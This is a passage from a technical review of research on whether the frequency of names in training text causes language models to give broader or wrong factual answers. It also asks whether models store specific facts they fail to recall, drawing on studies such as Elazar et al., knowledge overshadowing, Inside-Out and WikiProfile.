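Early in training, models stopped relying mainly on frequency to compare countries, but the fully trained models that Mozafari and colleagues tested could still roughly rank names by how often they had appeared. A model may therefore retain information about how common a name is without using it to answer every question. It is harder to predict whether a model will use this information to choose between "Ontario" and "Canada", because both answers are true and training does less to correct a preference for the more frequent one.

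## Do the counts cause the answers?

The correlations between counts and answers can't show that the counts produced the answers. To show that, researchers would need to know how the same model would have answered with different counts. Some have tried to estimate this from existing models. Others have changed the training text and retrained models, which is more direct but takes far more computing.

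### Estimating the effect without retraining

Elazar and colleagues worked mostly with existing models. They began with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first can influence the second. In their graph, facts about the world influence how often two names share a sentence and which sentences people write. Those sentences make up the training text, which shapes the model, and the model answers the prompt. To leave out an arrow is to assume that one item has no direct influence on another.

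The graph helps to identify factors that could create a misleading correlation by affecting both a supposed cause *X* and an outcome *Y*. If *Z* covers all of these factors, an adjustment formula gives the probability of *Y* when someone sets *X* to a chosen value, which statisticians write as do(*X*):

$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z = z)\,P(Z = z).$$

The formula compares cases that have the same *Z*, then averages the results, giving more weight to the more common values of *Z*.

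For subject-object co-occurrence, *X* is whether a candidate answer shares more sentences with the subject than any other candidate does, and *Y* is whether the model gives that candidate. *Z* is the number of shared sentences, grouped into five classes from "at most 1" to "more than 1,000". For each subject and wording, Elazar and colleagues compared the candidate that shares the most sentences with the subject to the one that shares the second most. In BERT's training text, for example, the web browser Safari shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google, so for the prompt "Safari is a product of" they compared "Apple" with "Google", whose counts fall in the same class.

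The effect is how much more often the model gives the most frequent candidate than the runner-up. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives them 50% and 20% of the time when counts are above 1,000, and 15% and 5% of the time when counts are smaller. If 30% of cases have counts above 1,000, the overall effect is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 percentage points.

A model that had learned who makes Safari would also answer "Apple", whatever the counts were. Elazar and colleagues therefore added 194 altered patterns, covering 35 relations, that call for the same type of answer but should change the answer. If a model completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France", it seems to be following the association between the two names rather than the wording. In another of their examples, the model did not follow the counts and completed "Safari was sold to" with "Boeing".

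They estimated the other two effects with similar comparisons. For pattern-object co-occurrence, they compared the two names that appear most often with a wording. For exact match, they compared two wordings of the same fact, one that appears in the training text and one that doesn't.

### The same text had different effects on BERT and RoBERTa

The table gives the effects in percentage points. The last row is a control that used untrained models with random parameters.

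| Model | Subject-object | Pattern-object | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| BERT-large | 19.8 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| 25 retrained copies of BERT-base (average) | 17.8 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| ALBERT (range over four sizes) | 14.0 to 16.5 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.8 | 16.6 | 5.4 |
| Untrained models (range) | −0.1 to 0.5 | −3.5 to 3.6 | −0.8 to 0.1 |

Subject-object co-occurrence had the largest effect in both BERT and ALBERT, a more compact variant of BERT. This effect varied little (standard deviation 0.6 points) across the 25 copies of BERT-base, which started from different random parameters and were trained on the text in different orders. The controls for this effect were close to zero. The pattern-object controls were noisier, so the smallest pattern-object effect, 3.1 points for ALBERT-base, could be noise.

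Elazar and colleagues say that 18.5% of BERT-base's predictions depend on subject-object co-occurrence. But this figure is the difference between two rates, and many pairs of rates would produce it. It also leaves most of BERT-base's answers unexplained.

RoBERTa-base reversed the order, with a small subject-object effect and a large pattern-object effect. Because RoBERTa's original training text is not public, Elazar and colleagues trained their own copy on BERT's training text. The co-occurrence counts were therefore identical for both models, yet the subject-object effect was three times as large in BERT, so the counts alone don't determine how strongly they affect a model's answers. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because BERT and ALBERT, unlike RoBERTa, were also trained to judge how two sentences fit together.

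Elazar and colleagues also tested RoBERTa after each of its 83 passes through the training text. The two co-occurrence effects settled after about 20 passes. The exact-match effect stayed near zero for about 30 passes and then rose slowly, as one would expect if the model was beginning to memorize whole sentences.

### Large effects for capitals, almost none for birthplaces

These averages combine relations with very different effects. Across the 25 copies of BERT-base, the subject-object effect was about 58 points for manufacturers and for capitals, 51 for continents, 1.9 for places of birth, and zero for occupations. Elazar and colleagues introduce their method with Barack Obama's birthplace, although birthplace was among the relations where subject-object co-occurrence mattered least.

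The small subject-object effect counts against the explanation that a model says J. K. Rowling was born in England because England is often mentioned beside her name. But the models may still not have learned most people's birthplaces. If they answered with a few common cities instead, the subject-object effect would be small and many answers would be wrong.

The pattern-object effect varied just as much. It was about 50 points for music genres and for membership of organizations, but 0.4 for capitals. A model's answer can therefore depend on the subject for one relation and on the wording for another.

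Most of these comparisons could not have revealed a preference for broader answers. Elazar and colleagues let the model choose only among names that correctly answer some question about the same relation. When the relation is a place's country, nearly all the candidates are countries, so the model chooses between "Canada" and "France", not between "Canada" and "Ontario". The capital relation is an exception because provinces have capitals too, so its candidates include both provinces and countries.

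In one of their examples of this relation, the correct answer is Papua, a province of Indonesia whose capital is Jayapura. The model completed "Jayapura is the capital city of" with the broader name "Indonesia", even though the training text includes the sentence "Jayapura is the capital city of Papua" and Jayapura and Papua appear together in 112 sentences.

Here the broader name is also wrong, because the capital of Indonesia is Jakarta. A city in a province is also in the country, but the capital of a province is not necessarily the capital of the country. "Indonesia" is therefore a common wrong answer that contains the right one, which makes it more like the Toronto example than "London" is as the birthplace of someone born in Detroit.

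It's also unclear whether subject-object co-occurrence produced the answer. When the prompt was "The capital city of ___ is Jayapura", the model answered "Nepal". If it had relied only on the names that appear with Jayapura, it would have given the same answer for both wordings. The examples also don't show a general preference for countries over provinces, because the model correctly answered "Alberta" for Edmonton in both wordings. Edmonton and Alberta appear together in 7,147 sentences, so the model had far more chances to learn that fact.

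### What the estimate takes for granted

The adjustment formula works only if *Z* includes everything that influences both the cause and the outcome. Statisticians call this the ignorability assumption, and no test on the observed data can confirm it. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a sensitivity analysis to future work. Such an analysis would estimate how strong an overlooked factor would have to be to explain the result.

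The correctness of an answer is one possible confounder. "France" is the name that appears most often with Paris, and it is also the correct answer to "Paris is the capital of". The adjustment for subject-object co-occurrence accounts for the size of the count but not for whether the answer is correct. The altered patterns are meant to address this, but some do so only partly. For example, a model that had learned the capital of France but overlooked the word "not" would complete "Paris is not the capital of" with "France", as would a model that ignored the wording altogether.

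Elazar and colleagues also calculated the effect for a hypothetical model that always answers correctly. The effect was only 0.23 points, which they attributed to their experimental design. Such a small effect suggests that correct answers don't inflate the estimate much. That is hard to reconcile with the Paris example, where the correct answer is also the most frequent name.

Another difficulty is that the size classes are wide. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, but both counts fall in the class above 1,000, so the comparison ignores a tenfold difference. Narrower classes would also be a problem, because two candidates with nearly equal counts differ mainly in which one ranks first. The method estimates the effect of being the most frequent candidate, not how much the answer would change if the text contained 100 more sentences about Paris and Germany.

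### Hiding words in the prompt

Another way to study causes without retraining is to change what the model reads when it answers. In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) gave masked models Wikipedia sentences with a factual word or phrase missing. They then hid some of the remaining words and measured how much worse the models did.

One of Li and colleagues' examples is a sentence about Columbus that lacks his date of death. Hiding "Columbus" and "died" removes the words that determine the answer. Hiding "died" and "was" removes the words next to the gap, and hiding "Columbus" and "explorer" removes the words most strongly associated with the missing date. They always hid the same number of words from a given sentence, and also hid random words for comparison.

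| Words hidden | BERT-base accuracy | RoBERTa-large accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 42.8% |
| Random words | 26.7% | 32.7% |
| Words that determine the answer | 22.1% | 28.3% |
| Words most associated with the answer | 19.7% | 21.2% |
| Words next to the gap | 2.7% | 9.0% |

The nearest words mattered by far the most. Associated words mattered more than the words that determine the answer, but for BERT-base the difference was only 2.4 percentage points. Many words, such as "Columbus" in the example, belong to both groups, so the comparison depends on the words that belong to only one.

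Li and colleagues then asked about some of the same facts in new wordings. Models did better on facts for which they had relied more on the words that determine the answer, and worse where they had relied more on the nearest words. Relying on associated words made little or no difference. This suggests that models can use the wrong clues to fill a gap in a familiar sentence and then fail when the sentence is reworded.

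These results show which words in a prompt influence the answer, but not why the model learned to use them. The measure of association also differs from a raw count. Like mutual information, it is higher for words that occur mostly with each other, so a common name like "Canada" has no built-in advantage over "Ontario".

### Training on controlled frequencies

Experimenters who write the training text themselves can set the frequencies directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used this approach to study what happens when a model answers as if part of the prompt were absent. If the prompt contains two conditions, *A* and *B*, then *A* overshadows *B* when

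$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A).$$

For example, a model asked for female researchers in deep learning may name Yoshua Bengio, who is a man, because "deep learning" has overshadowed "female".

The definition covers both kinds of co-occurrence. The model is relying on subject-object co-occurrence when "Toronto" overshadows "is located in", and on pattern-object co-occurrence when "is located in" overshadows "Toronto". If a model answered "Canada" when asked for Toronto's province, "Toronto" would be overshadowing "province".

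In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues took existing models and trained them further on invented facts, such as where an event took place. For every fact with a rare answer, the new training text contained 10, 25, 50 or 100 facts with a popular one. The researchers then measured how often the model gave the popular answer to a prompt that called for the rare one. They divided this rate by how often it gave the popular answer where that answer was right:

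$$R = \frac{p(\text{popular answer} \mid \text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{popular answer} \mid \text{popular prompt})}.$$

For Llama-2-7B, *R* on the location questions rose from 51% at a ratio of 10:1 to 74% at 100:1. For the much smaller Pythia-410M, it rose from 30% to 60%. Every sentence in the new text agreed with the invented facts, so the models had not copied the errors from it.

Because *R* is a ratio, it can be high even when the model doesn't give the popular answer very often. A model that gives the popular answer to 40% of both kinds of prompt has an *R* of 100%. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), a later paper on the same effect, reports both an absolute and a relative rate, which makes such cases easier to spot.

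It was unclear how much the models' earlier knowledge had influenced the results of the further training. To remove that influence, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. The sequences had no meaning, so the researchers could control exactly how often each one appeared. They varied the ratio of popular to rare sequences from 2:1 to 100:1.

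They also varied how much of the prompt the popular and rare sequences shared. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only the word "singer" distinguishes the prompt from one about a famous politician. One of the prompt's seven words is distinguishing, so its relative length is 7/1 = 7. A high value means that the words that should decide the answer make up a small part of the prompt.

The error rate *R* rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the popularity ratio *P*, of the relative length *L* and of the model size *S*:

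$$R(P) = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log \frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log \frac{S}{S_c}.$$

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, each doubling of the popularity ratio adds the same number of points to the error rate. Llama-2-7B's results on the location questions in the 2024 study fit this fairly well. Its error rate rises by an average of about seven points per doubling between ratios of 10:1 and 100:1.

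Zhang and colleagues used the law from the random-token experiments to predict error rates for models trained further on ordinary sentences. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, so if the actual rate were 50%, a typical prediction would be about 46% or 54%.

A straight line can't fit every ratio, because the error rate can't exceed 100%. In the 2024 study, Llama-2-7B was already at 100% on random tokens at a ratio of 100:1. The effect of model size is also less regular than the law suggests. Across the Pythia models in that study, the average error rate was 77% at 160 million parameters, 78 to 79% at the next three sizes and 82% at 2.8 billion.

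These experiments are much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because the researchers chose the ratios. The published example of a 2:1 set has two popular facts and one rare one. If the larger sets also contain only one rare fact, the model had the same opportunity to learn it at every ratio, so the extra errors came from competition with the popular answer.

In a sample set for the location task, five different events go with Dubai and one goes with Istanbul, and all six prompts begin with the same question. Dubai is frequent with the question but not with the event that took place in Istanbul, so the location task tests pattern-object co-occurrence. This fits the S-TEST results, where hiding the subject made models strongly favor the broader location, but it provides little evidence about whether frequent mentions of Canada beside Toronto have the same effect.

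The answer that models favor in these studies is also false, so training penalizes a model whenever it favors "Dubai" for the Istanbul event. Training does less to correct a preference between two true answers, so frequency might have a larger effect in that case, but neither overshadowing study measured it.

### Removing documents from real text

Experiments on real training text are less controlled, but they use sentences that people actually write. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web pages. They then grouped trivia questions by how many documents contained both the main name in the question and the answer. They sampled 100 questions from each range, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000 documents, and deleted all of those documents for the sampled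 questions. This removed about 30% of C4, and they trained a second model on the rest.

The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many of these documents. On questions with few, both models did poorly, so deleting the documents made little difference. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that the correlation they and others had found between the number of documents and accuracy is probably causal.

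Part of the drop may be due to shorter training. The second model had less text, so it trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. Also testing them on questions whose documents remained would have shown how much the shorter training lowered accuracy.

A bigger problem for the co-occurrence explanation is that deleting every document with both names removes statements of the fact as well as incidental mentions, so the experiment can't show which the model needed. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 such documents. A third had enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information.

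The scoring would also have hidden a move to broader answers. For example, the accepted answers to a question about which city Dante was born in are "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy". The deletions for such a question would target documents that mention both Dante and Florence, and leave those that mention Dante and Italy without Florence. If the second model switched from "Florence" to "Italy", its score would stay the same. Comparing the two models' answers to questions like this would be an easy first test of whether changing the counts can change how specific the answers are.

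In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes. They used OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters, whose developers have published the training text and copies of the models saved at various points in training. They picked facts that a model began to get right during a short stretch of training. They then went back to the start of that stretch, replaced some of the documents and trained the model again.

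| Change to the text | Documents replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that contain both the subject and the answer | 0.5 to 4.7% | Accuracy falls but stays 31 to 67 points above the baseline |
| Remove documents that contain either name | 17 to 44% | The model no longer learns the facts |
| Add documents that contain both names | 1.3 to 9.9% | The model learns more of the facts early, but not all |

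The baseline always picks the most common answer for the relation. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the edits seem to have affected the facts they targeted rather than the model as a whole. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each of these training runs five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

Co-occurrence therefore helped the models learn, but they learned many of the facts during a stretch of training with no documents containing both names. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the models may have remembered earlier documents or connected facts from several documents. The second possibility matters for broader answers because a model could learn that Toronto is in Canada from one document that puts Toronto in Ontario and another that puts Ontario in Canada. Neither document would add to the count for Toronto and Canada.

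All of this retraining was within the first few thousand steps, and an effect that appears so early may not last. For example, Chan and colleagues found that OLMo-2 32B stopped relying mainly on the frequency of names.

Another experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues is closer to the Toronto example, although it concerns gender rather than places. They gave the models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. The models did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. The researchers then changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender in training documents that mentioned these professions, and trained the models again. The gap shrank in both models, both for professions associated with men and for those associated with women.

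Here the edits changed which words appeared together without removing any documents, and the models' preference between two possible answers changed too. The pronouns only had to appear in the same document as the profession, not refer to the person who held it. But some surely did, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of incidental co-occurrence.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often the broader and the specific answer appear with a subject. Srinivas and colleagues compared specific and generic completions, but they used models that were already trained and did not change the training text. The studies that did change the text measured whether models learned facts or gave false answers.

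Researchers could run the experiment with invented places, because they could write every sentence about them. Suppose the invented town of Velm is in the province of Ostra, in the country of Karland, and other invented towns also have a province and a country. Some sentences would state where a town is, such as "Velm is located in Ostra". Others would mention a town and another place without saying where the town is, such as "An orchestra from Karland played in Velm". Half the towns could have the first set of counts below, and the other half the second.

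| Sentences about each town | Country-heavy towns | Province-heavy towns |
|---|---|---|
| State its location, naming the province | 16 | 16 |
| State its location, naming the country | 4 | 4 |
| Mention the province incidentally | 40 | 400 |
| Mention the country incidentally | 400 | 40 |

A second model would be trained on the same text with the two groups of towns swapped. Each town would then be country-heavy for one model and province-heavy for the other, so a quirk of its name could not explain a difference in the answers. If each country and province had equal numbers of towns from both groups, the swap would not change how often each place name appears overall or how often it follows "is located in". Pattern-object co-occurrence therefore could not explain a difference either.

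If only the statements of location matter, a town should get the same answer from both models. If incidental mentions leak into the answer, the country should be more probable in the model where the town is country-heavy. The size of the difference depends on how the model combines the two sources. Suppose it multiplies their odds, as in the second version of the Rowling calculation, with a weight *w* on the statements of location:

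$$\log \frac{P(\text{country})}{P(\text{province})} = w \log \frac{4}{16} + (1-w) \log \frac{\text{all sentences with the country}}{\text{all sentences with the province}}.$$

The second fraction is 404/56 for a country-heavy town and 44/416 for a province-heavy one. If *w* were 0.5 and these were the only two names considered, the country would get 57% of the probability for the first town and 14% for the second, so the model's preferred answer would change. If *w* were 0.9, the country would get 26% and 19%, so the model would prefer the province for both towns and the effect would show only in the probabilities.

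Incidental mentions could also be reasonable evidence of a town's location, since orchestras often play in their own country. Some towns should therefore have 400 incidental mentions of a foreign country. If the model began to place these towns in the wrong country, the same process would produce both broader answers and common wrong answers. If its answers shifted towards a town's own country but never towards a foreign one, the two kinds of error would probably need different explanations.

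Further versions of the text could test the other routes to a broader answer. Changing the 16:4 split between province and country would test usage. Repeating the location statements less often would test pooling, because the model might then learn a town's country but not its province. In every version, the researchers would also have to ask the model for the province directly, to check that it had learned it.

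The pieces of this design already exist. *LECAT* (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2, with 68 million parameters, from scratch on simple stories and inserted sentences about invented groups, such as "valins", at a fixed rate of one in every 100 samples. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) used texts about invented capitals that mention several random cities around the correct one. The correct pair of names therefore doesn't stand out in the counts, and only the meaning of the text identifies the right answer.

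A model that small might behave differently from a large one, and invented sentences are more uniform than real text. A follow-up could insert the same towns into part of OLMo 2's training text and restart training from a saved copy of the model, as Nadkarni and colleagues did. Inserting them at several points in training would also show whether a preference for the country fades as the model learns more.

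## Does the model store the specific answer it does not give?

If a model never learned that Toronto is in Ontario, "Canada" is the best answer it has, and there is no more specific answer for frequency to override. The co-occurrence explanation therefore holds only if models store facts that they don't produce when asked. Recent studies show that models often store such facts, but these studies mostly count wrong answers, and several leave out questions to which a broader answer would also be true.

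### How many stored facts do models fail to recall?

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to test storage and recall separately. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. They gave the questions to 13 models and collected more than four million responses, half of them with "thinking", in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was a founding member of the Scottish band Love and Money. Two of the questions test whether a model encodes this. In one, the model continues a Wikipedia passage that stops just before Paterson's name. The other follows the same passage with a question about the bassist, because a chatbot might continue the passage sensibly without naming him. Four plain questions test recall, two by asking who the bassist was and two by asking which band Paterson formed. The other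 four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either passage test, and as recalled only if the model passes all four plain tests. The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for five of the models.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
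| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The smallest Gemma model failed mostly because it had not stored the facts.

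Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from their definitions, because passing at least one of two tests is much easier than passing all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass at least one of the two passage tests 99% of the time but all four plain ones only 66% of the time, which is close to what the strongest models did. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

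The backward questions also matter less here, because a model that says Toronto is in Canada has answered a forward question, from subject to object. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, so it failed at least one forward question for about 17% of the facts it had stored.

The results for rare facts are closer to what the co-occurrence explanation predicts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most viewed, a gap of 5 percentage points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most viewed, a gap of 21 points. The stricter recall test probably widens this gap too, and page views only approximate how often the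 training text states a fact. Still, the result suggests that strong models now store many rare facts that they can't readily produce.

### Ranking an answer without producing it

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored answers in a model's activations. They measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer to a question with every wrong one and checking which gets the higher score:

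$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}.$$

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it generates the answer or the probability that it outputs "correct" when asked to check the answer. It can also come from a probe that estimates from the model's activations whether the answer is right. The model has hidden knowledge if *K* is clearly higher with the probe than with any score based on the output.

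They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was not among them. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be 40%). The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

In their worked example, they asked Gemma, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

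| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so *K* is 3/8. When they are ranked by the probe, both correct answers rank above all four wrong ones, so *K* is 1.

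The error probably comes from the association between "B58" and BMW, although Gekhman and colleagues did not count how often the two appear together. "BMW" is a common wrong answer, not a broader one. The two correct answers are more relevant to the Toronto example, because Volvo Buses is a part of Volvo. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" far higher than "Volvo", yet in 1,000 attempts Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" but sometimes produced "Volvo". This is only one question, though, and Gemma may have produced "Volvo" because the question contains the word.

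Gemma failed to produce "Volvo Buses", and it failed in the same way on other questions. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 answers was right.

However, a perfect *K* means only that the correct answer ranked first, which it can do with a low score. The probe was also trained on 2,000 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, while the output probabilities were used without such training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the tested facts out of this training, but the probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. Like the probes that Srinivas and colleagues used on real and invented names, it shows that information is present but not that the model can use it.

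### Reinforcement learning can bring stored answers out

Better evidence that models can use this information comes from Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model answers questions and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model never sees the correct answer. For each question it gives five answers, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

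$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If one of five answers is right, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right answer gets a value of 2, which raises its probability, and each wrong answer gets −0.5. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

The models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning. Yang and colleagues removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the models could not have learned the tested facts during this training. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on four sets of questions before and after the training.

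| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions, where the models found a right answer so rarely that training had almost nothing to reinforce. Training directly on the correct answers helped much less on most of the other sets.

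Yang and colleagues wanted to find out where the gains came from. They took the test questions that each model first got wrong under greedy decoding and sampled 128 answers to each from the untrained model. If the right answer came up 9 to 16 times, the trained model got the question right about 52% of the time. If it never came up, the trained model still got 6 to 13% of the questions right.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of several sampled answers was right. With one or two samples, the trained models did as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. With 256 samples, the two did nearly equally well. They conclude that the training mostly raised the probability of right answers that had been unlikely, and added few or no new facts.

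A model could produce the right answer somewhere among 256 samples by luck, without having stored it. If it picked at random among 100 cities each time, it would name the right one at least once about 92% of the time. Luck is a poor explanation for the trained models' results, though, because they put the right answer first on many questions they had not been trained on.

The most useful training questions were those whose right answer had not come up in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. An answer with a probability of 0.5% would be missing from 128 samples about half the time. Training drew 40 answers to each question, so an answer with that probability would appear at least once for about 18% of such questions, even if its probability never rose. Each time it appeared, training would make it more likely.

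Majority voting, which picks a model's most frequent answer out of many, did not have this effect. Voting over 32 answers helped only slightly, and using 8 or 64 instead made no meaningful difference. If a model generates "Canada" 30% of the time and "Ontario" 20%, voting over more answers only makes "Canada" more likely to win.

The gains from reinforcement learning may be smaller than they look. The answers were graded by another language model, and Yang and colleagues compared its grades with people's on 100 answers from before the training and 100 from after. The grader never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it rejected 11 of the 56 answers that people accepted from before the training and 5 of the 64 that they accepted from after. On these answers, accuracy rose by 14 points by the grader's marks and by 8 by people's. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the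 measured improvement came from answers becoming easier to grade.

### The first token and the value of thinking

A model may store the correct answer but fail to give it because it chooses the wrong first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them write the rest. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made the models less accurate.

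The first token is also a hint, since few places begin with "Ont". To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned the same probability. The models continued the correct openings more confidently, even when those openings were not among their top choices, so they seem to have recognized the start of the correct answer.

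A model completing "Toronto is located in" also has to choose between "Canada" and "Ontario" at the first token. It could choose "Canada" and still be able to finish "Ontario" correctly once it had started that answer. Sok and colleagues found that the hint worked about two-thirds of the time when the model had ranked the correct token second to fifth, but less than a third of the time when it had ranked the token below the top thousand.

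Thinking lets models recall many stored answers without any hint. In WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They recovered fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded, so thinking seems mainly to help models reach stored facts rather than work out new ones. Thinking helped most with rare facts, and narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap between rare and popular facts from 21.4 to 12.5 points.

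These questions take only one step to answer, so it isn't obvious why thinking helps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons. One is that the model gets more computation before it answers. They replaced the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Real thinking helped more, and repeating the sentence beyond about 2,000 tokens began to lower accuracy on the first set.

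The other reason is that the model recalls related facts while thinking. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts from the thinking text, removed any that gave the answer away, and showed the rest to the same model with thinking switched off. This short list alone recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured by how often at least one of several answers was right. But answers were more likely to be wrong when the model had invented some of the facts.

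*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not by default make the best use of thinking to recall what they have learned, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

### Are the answers given instead broader or just wrong?

In WikiProfile, a model fails a question only if at least half of its graded responses are false, and the grade leaves out responses at a different level of detail from the expected answer. The graders' instructions include the example of a question about the profession of Franki Raffles, a documentary photographer. A model that always replied "photographer" to a question like this would get no grade, so it would not have failed.

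Such responses were also rare. When Calderon and colleagues gave them slightly more than half credit, the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro recalled without thinking rose only from 72.4% to 74.3%, and GPT-5's share rose from 61.8% to 63.4%. So broader answers explain very little of the gap between storage and recall in this benchmark.

But the benchmark gives models little opportunity to answer more broadly, because its questions specify the level of detail required. A language model rewrote vague questions, and Calderon and colleagues discarded those for which a web search found more than one answer, so "Where is Toronto?" would not have remained in the benchmark in that form.

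The 2025 study by Gekhman and colleagues goes further by excluding whole relations. It covers spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, but not birthplaces or locations, because a correct answer to those could name a city, a state or a country. One of the two sets of questions in *Thinking to Recall* follows the same rule. These choices make grading more reliable, but they remove the two relations in S-TEST where the broader answer is usually more frequent.

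The reinforcement-learning study did not select questions this way, so it could include more answers that were broader than the expected ones. Its grader had only two labels, correct and incorrect, and its instructions treated incomplete answers as incorrect. If the expected answer was "Ontario", the grader would probably have marked "Canada" wrong. Some of the errors that training corrected may therefore have been true but broad answers, and some of the gain may have come from learning how much detail the questions required. Yang and colleagues don't report how many errors were of this kind. Regrading the answers from before and after training with a third label for broader answers would show how many there were, and whether reinforcement learning makes models more specific as well as more accurate.

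### What keeps a stored answer back?

These studies show that models suppress some right answers, but they do not show that more frequent answers cause the suppression. The recall gap between rare and popular facts is the best evidence that frequency plays a role. It fits the knowledge overshadowing described earlier, which *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also links to poor recall of rare facts. But a rare fact could also be hard to recall because the model learned it weakly, even if no particular answer competes with it.

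Calderon and colleagues suggest another cause, that recall depends on how closely a question resembles the text in which the model learned the fact. Their evidence is that models do worse on backward questions. The number of documents that mention both Bobby Paterson and Love and Money is the same whichever name the question starts from, so that number can't explain the difference. But the competing names do change with the direction, and a band may have more competing names than a bassist. When the models only had to pick the right answer from four options, most did no worse on backward questions than on forward ones.

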